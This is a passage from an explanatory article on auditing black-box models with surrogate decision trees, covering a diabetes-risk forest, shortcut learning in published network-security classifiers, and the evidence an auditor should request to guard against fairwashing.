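- They asked the physician, who knew of no medical link between these diagnoses and diabetes and suggested recent doctor visits as the reason.
- They tested this idea in the records. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no earlier visit had a significantly higher risk than those with exactly one, although one would expect people who visit a doctor to be sicker.
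- They extracted a tree from a second forest, trained on 402 patients of another healthcare provider, and found a similar subtree under "chest pain".

The third check supports the physician's explanation but doesn't prove it. A stronger test would compare patients with the same number of visits and see whether the diagnoses still made a difference.

An overall ranking of features would have missed the pattern. Abdominal pain, for example, had a correlation of +0.008 with high risk among all patients but −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol. The pattern matters because a clinic that followed the forest might withdraw preventive care from patients whose risk was low only because they had received that care. The forest also predicted the true labels poorly, with an F1 of 0.24, which is a reason not to rely on it whatever the tree shows.

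Comparing the two providers' trees also showed that the providers record high blood fats differently. The first gave 30% of its patients the code for the unspecified type and only 2% the code for the mixed type, while the second gave 18% and 19%. Counting the codes in the records is enough to confirm this difference, which is a reason to expect problems if one provider uses the other's model.

### Shortcuts in network-security models

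Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, used surrogate trees to examine published classifiers of internet traffic. They consider it generally impractical to replace black boxes with readable models in this field. Their program, Trustee, repeatedly trains a tree on part of the data and adds the cases where tree and black box disagree to the training data. It keeps the most faithful tree, prunes it to the few branches that handle the most inputs, and repeats the whole process several times. Finally, it returns the tree whose outputs agree best with those of the others. (This guards against unusual trees, but trees with the same outputs can still test different features.)

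The first classifier was a neural network that distinguished traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN) from other traffic, using the first 784 bytes of each recording. Trustee produced a tree with just three tests, on bytes 43, 47 and 49, that matched the network on every test case. Jacobs and colleagues inspected the recordings and found that the ordinary traffic always began with an Ethernet header, which contains hardware addresses, while about 90% of the VPN traffic had none. The missing header shifted the bytes that followed, so the tree was separating two recording formats. Byte 49, for example, held a protocol number in most VPN recordings and part of a hardware address in the others.

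To test whether the network relied on the same bytes as the tree, the researchers altered those bytes in the VPN recordings to resemble ordinary traffic. A classifier that worked like the tree would have got every VPN recording wrong. The researchers then altered longer stretches of bytes.

| Bytes altered | Network's average F1 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
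| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The three bytes made no difference to the network's score. This is the coinciding-features problem in a real classifier. The tree matched the network on every test case but was wrong about which bytes the network needed. It still led the researchers to the flaw in the data, and the longer alterations showed that the network depended heavily on the start of each recording. But altering 128 bytes can also destroy useful information, so these tests do not show that everything the network used there was a shortcut.

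The second classifier was a random forest that recognised 13 kinds of attack. One was Heartbleed, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending back the contents of its memory. The full tree had 899 nodes. The root of the pruned tree identified every Heartbleed attack by the size of the largest packet from the server. When the researchers removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. The recordings showed that this was because the attacker had never closed the connection between messages.

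Jacobs and colleagues then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection each time. The forest detected none of them. The new attacks had packets of about the same size as the old ones, so the test at the tree's root should still have detected them. Here too, the tree revealed a real weakness but did not predict how the forest would behave on the new attacks. The forest's earlier perfect score for Heartbleed was based on as few as three test cases.

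In the third case, each of the 4,480 features was a single bit from a packet. The tree mainly tested bits of the "time to live", a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through. In the training data, this counter largely revealed which computer had sent the traffic, because the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside. The researchers removed these bits and other prominent features, then retrained the classifier. It still reached an F1 of 0.990 using only bits from one optional part of the header. Because retraining creates a new classifier, this result shows that the data offered many shortcuts, but not which ones the original classifier used. To test the original, they ran it on traffic from a university campus. Its average F1 fell from 0.999 to 0.282, and it recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service attempts.

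The last classifier, Kitsune, gives traffic an anomaly score. A tree with two tests predicted these scores with an R² of 0.94, using almost only the number of packets in a given time. The recorded attack, by a program called Mirai, sent about six times as many packets per second as normal traffic. When the researchers spaced out the attack's packets, Kitsune's scores fell into the range for harmless traffic, which directly confirmed that Kitsune depended on volume.

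Jacobs and colleagues stress that a tree alone cannot diagnose such problems and that an expert has to follow up on any signs of them in the tree. They could study only classifiers with public code and data, so their cases do not show how common these problems are.

### What an auditor should ask to see

In these cases, the researchers looked for flaws and had every reason to publish them. A company that explains its own model may have other motives, and a surrogate with high fidelity can present a model as fairer than it is, as Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, warn. An auditor should therefore not accept a tree and a fidelity score as sufficient, and should ask for the following:

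- The source of the inputs behind the fidelity score, with separate scores for the groups that matter and the results of repeated runs.
- f's own approval and error rates for each group. These come straight from its outputs, so no choice of surrogate can affect them.
- Other trees with about the same fidelity. Aïvodji and colleagues propose computing how much unfairness varies across high-fidelity surrogates. If it varies widely, a single tree is poor evidence either way.
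- A list of features that coincide, or nearly coincide, with those in the tree. A simple way to find them is to delete a feature, train T again and compare. If fidelity stays the same, the tree gives no evidence that f relies on the deleted feature.
- The results of queries that change one feature at a time, above all in combinations that are possible but missing from D.
- The accuracy of a small tree trained on the true labels, as in Rudin's weaker proposal.

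Most importantly, the auditor needs to be able to query f. Two queries are enough to find out that the bank in the payroll example ignores payroll accounts, which nobody could learn from only the tree and a table of past decisions.
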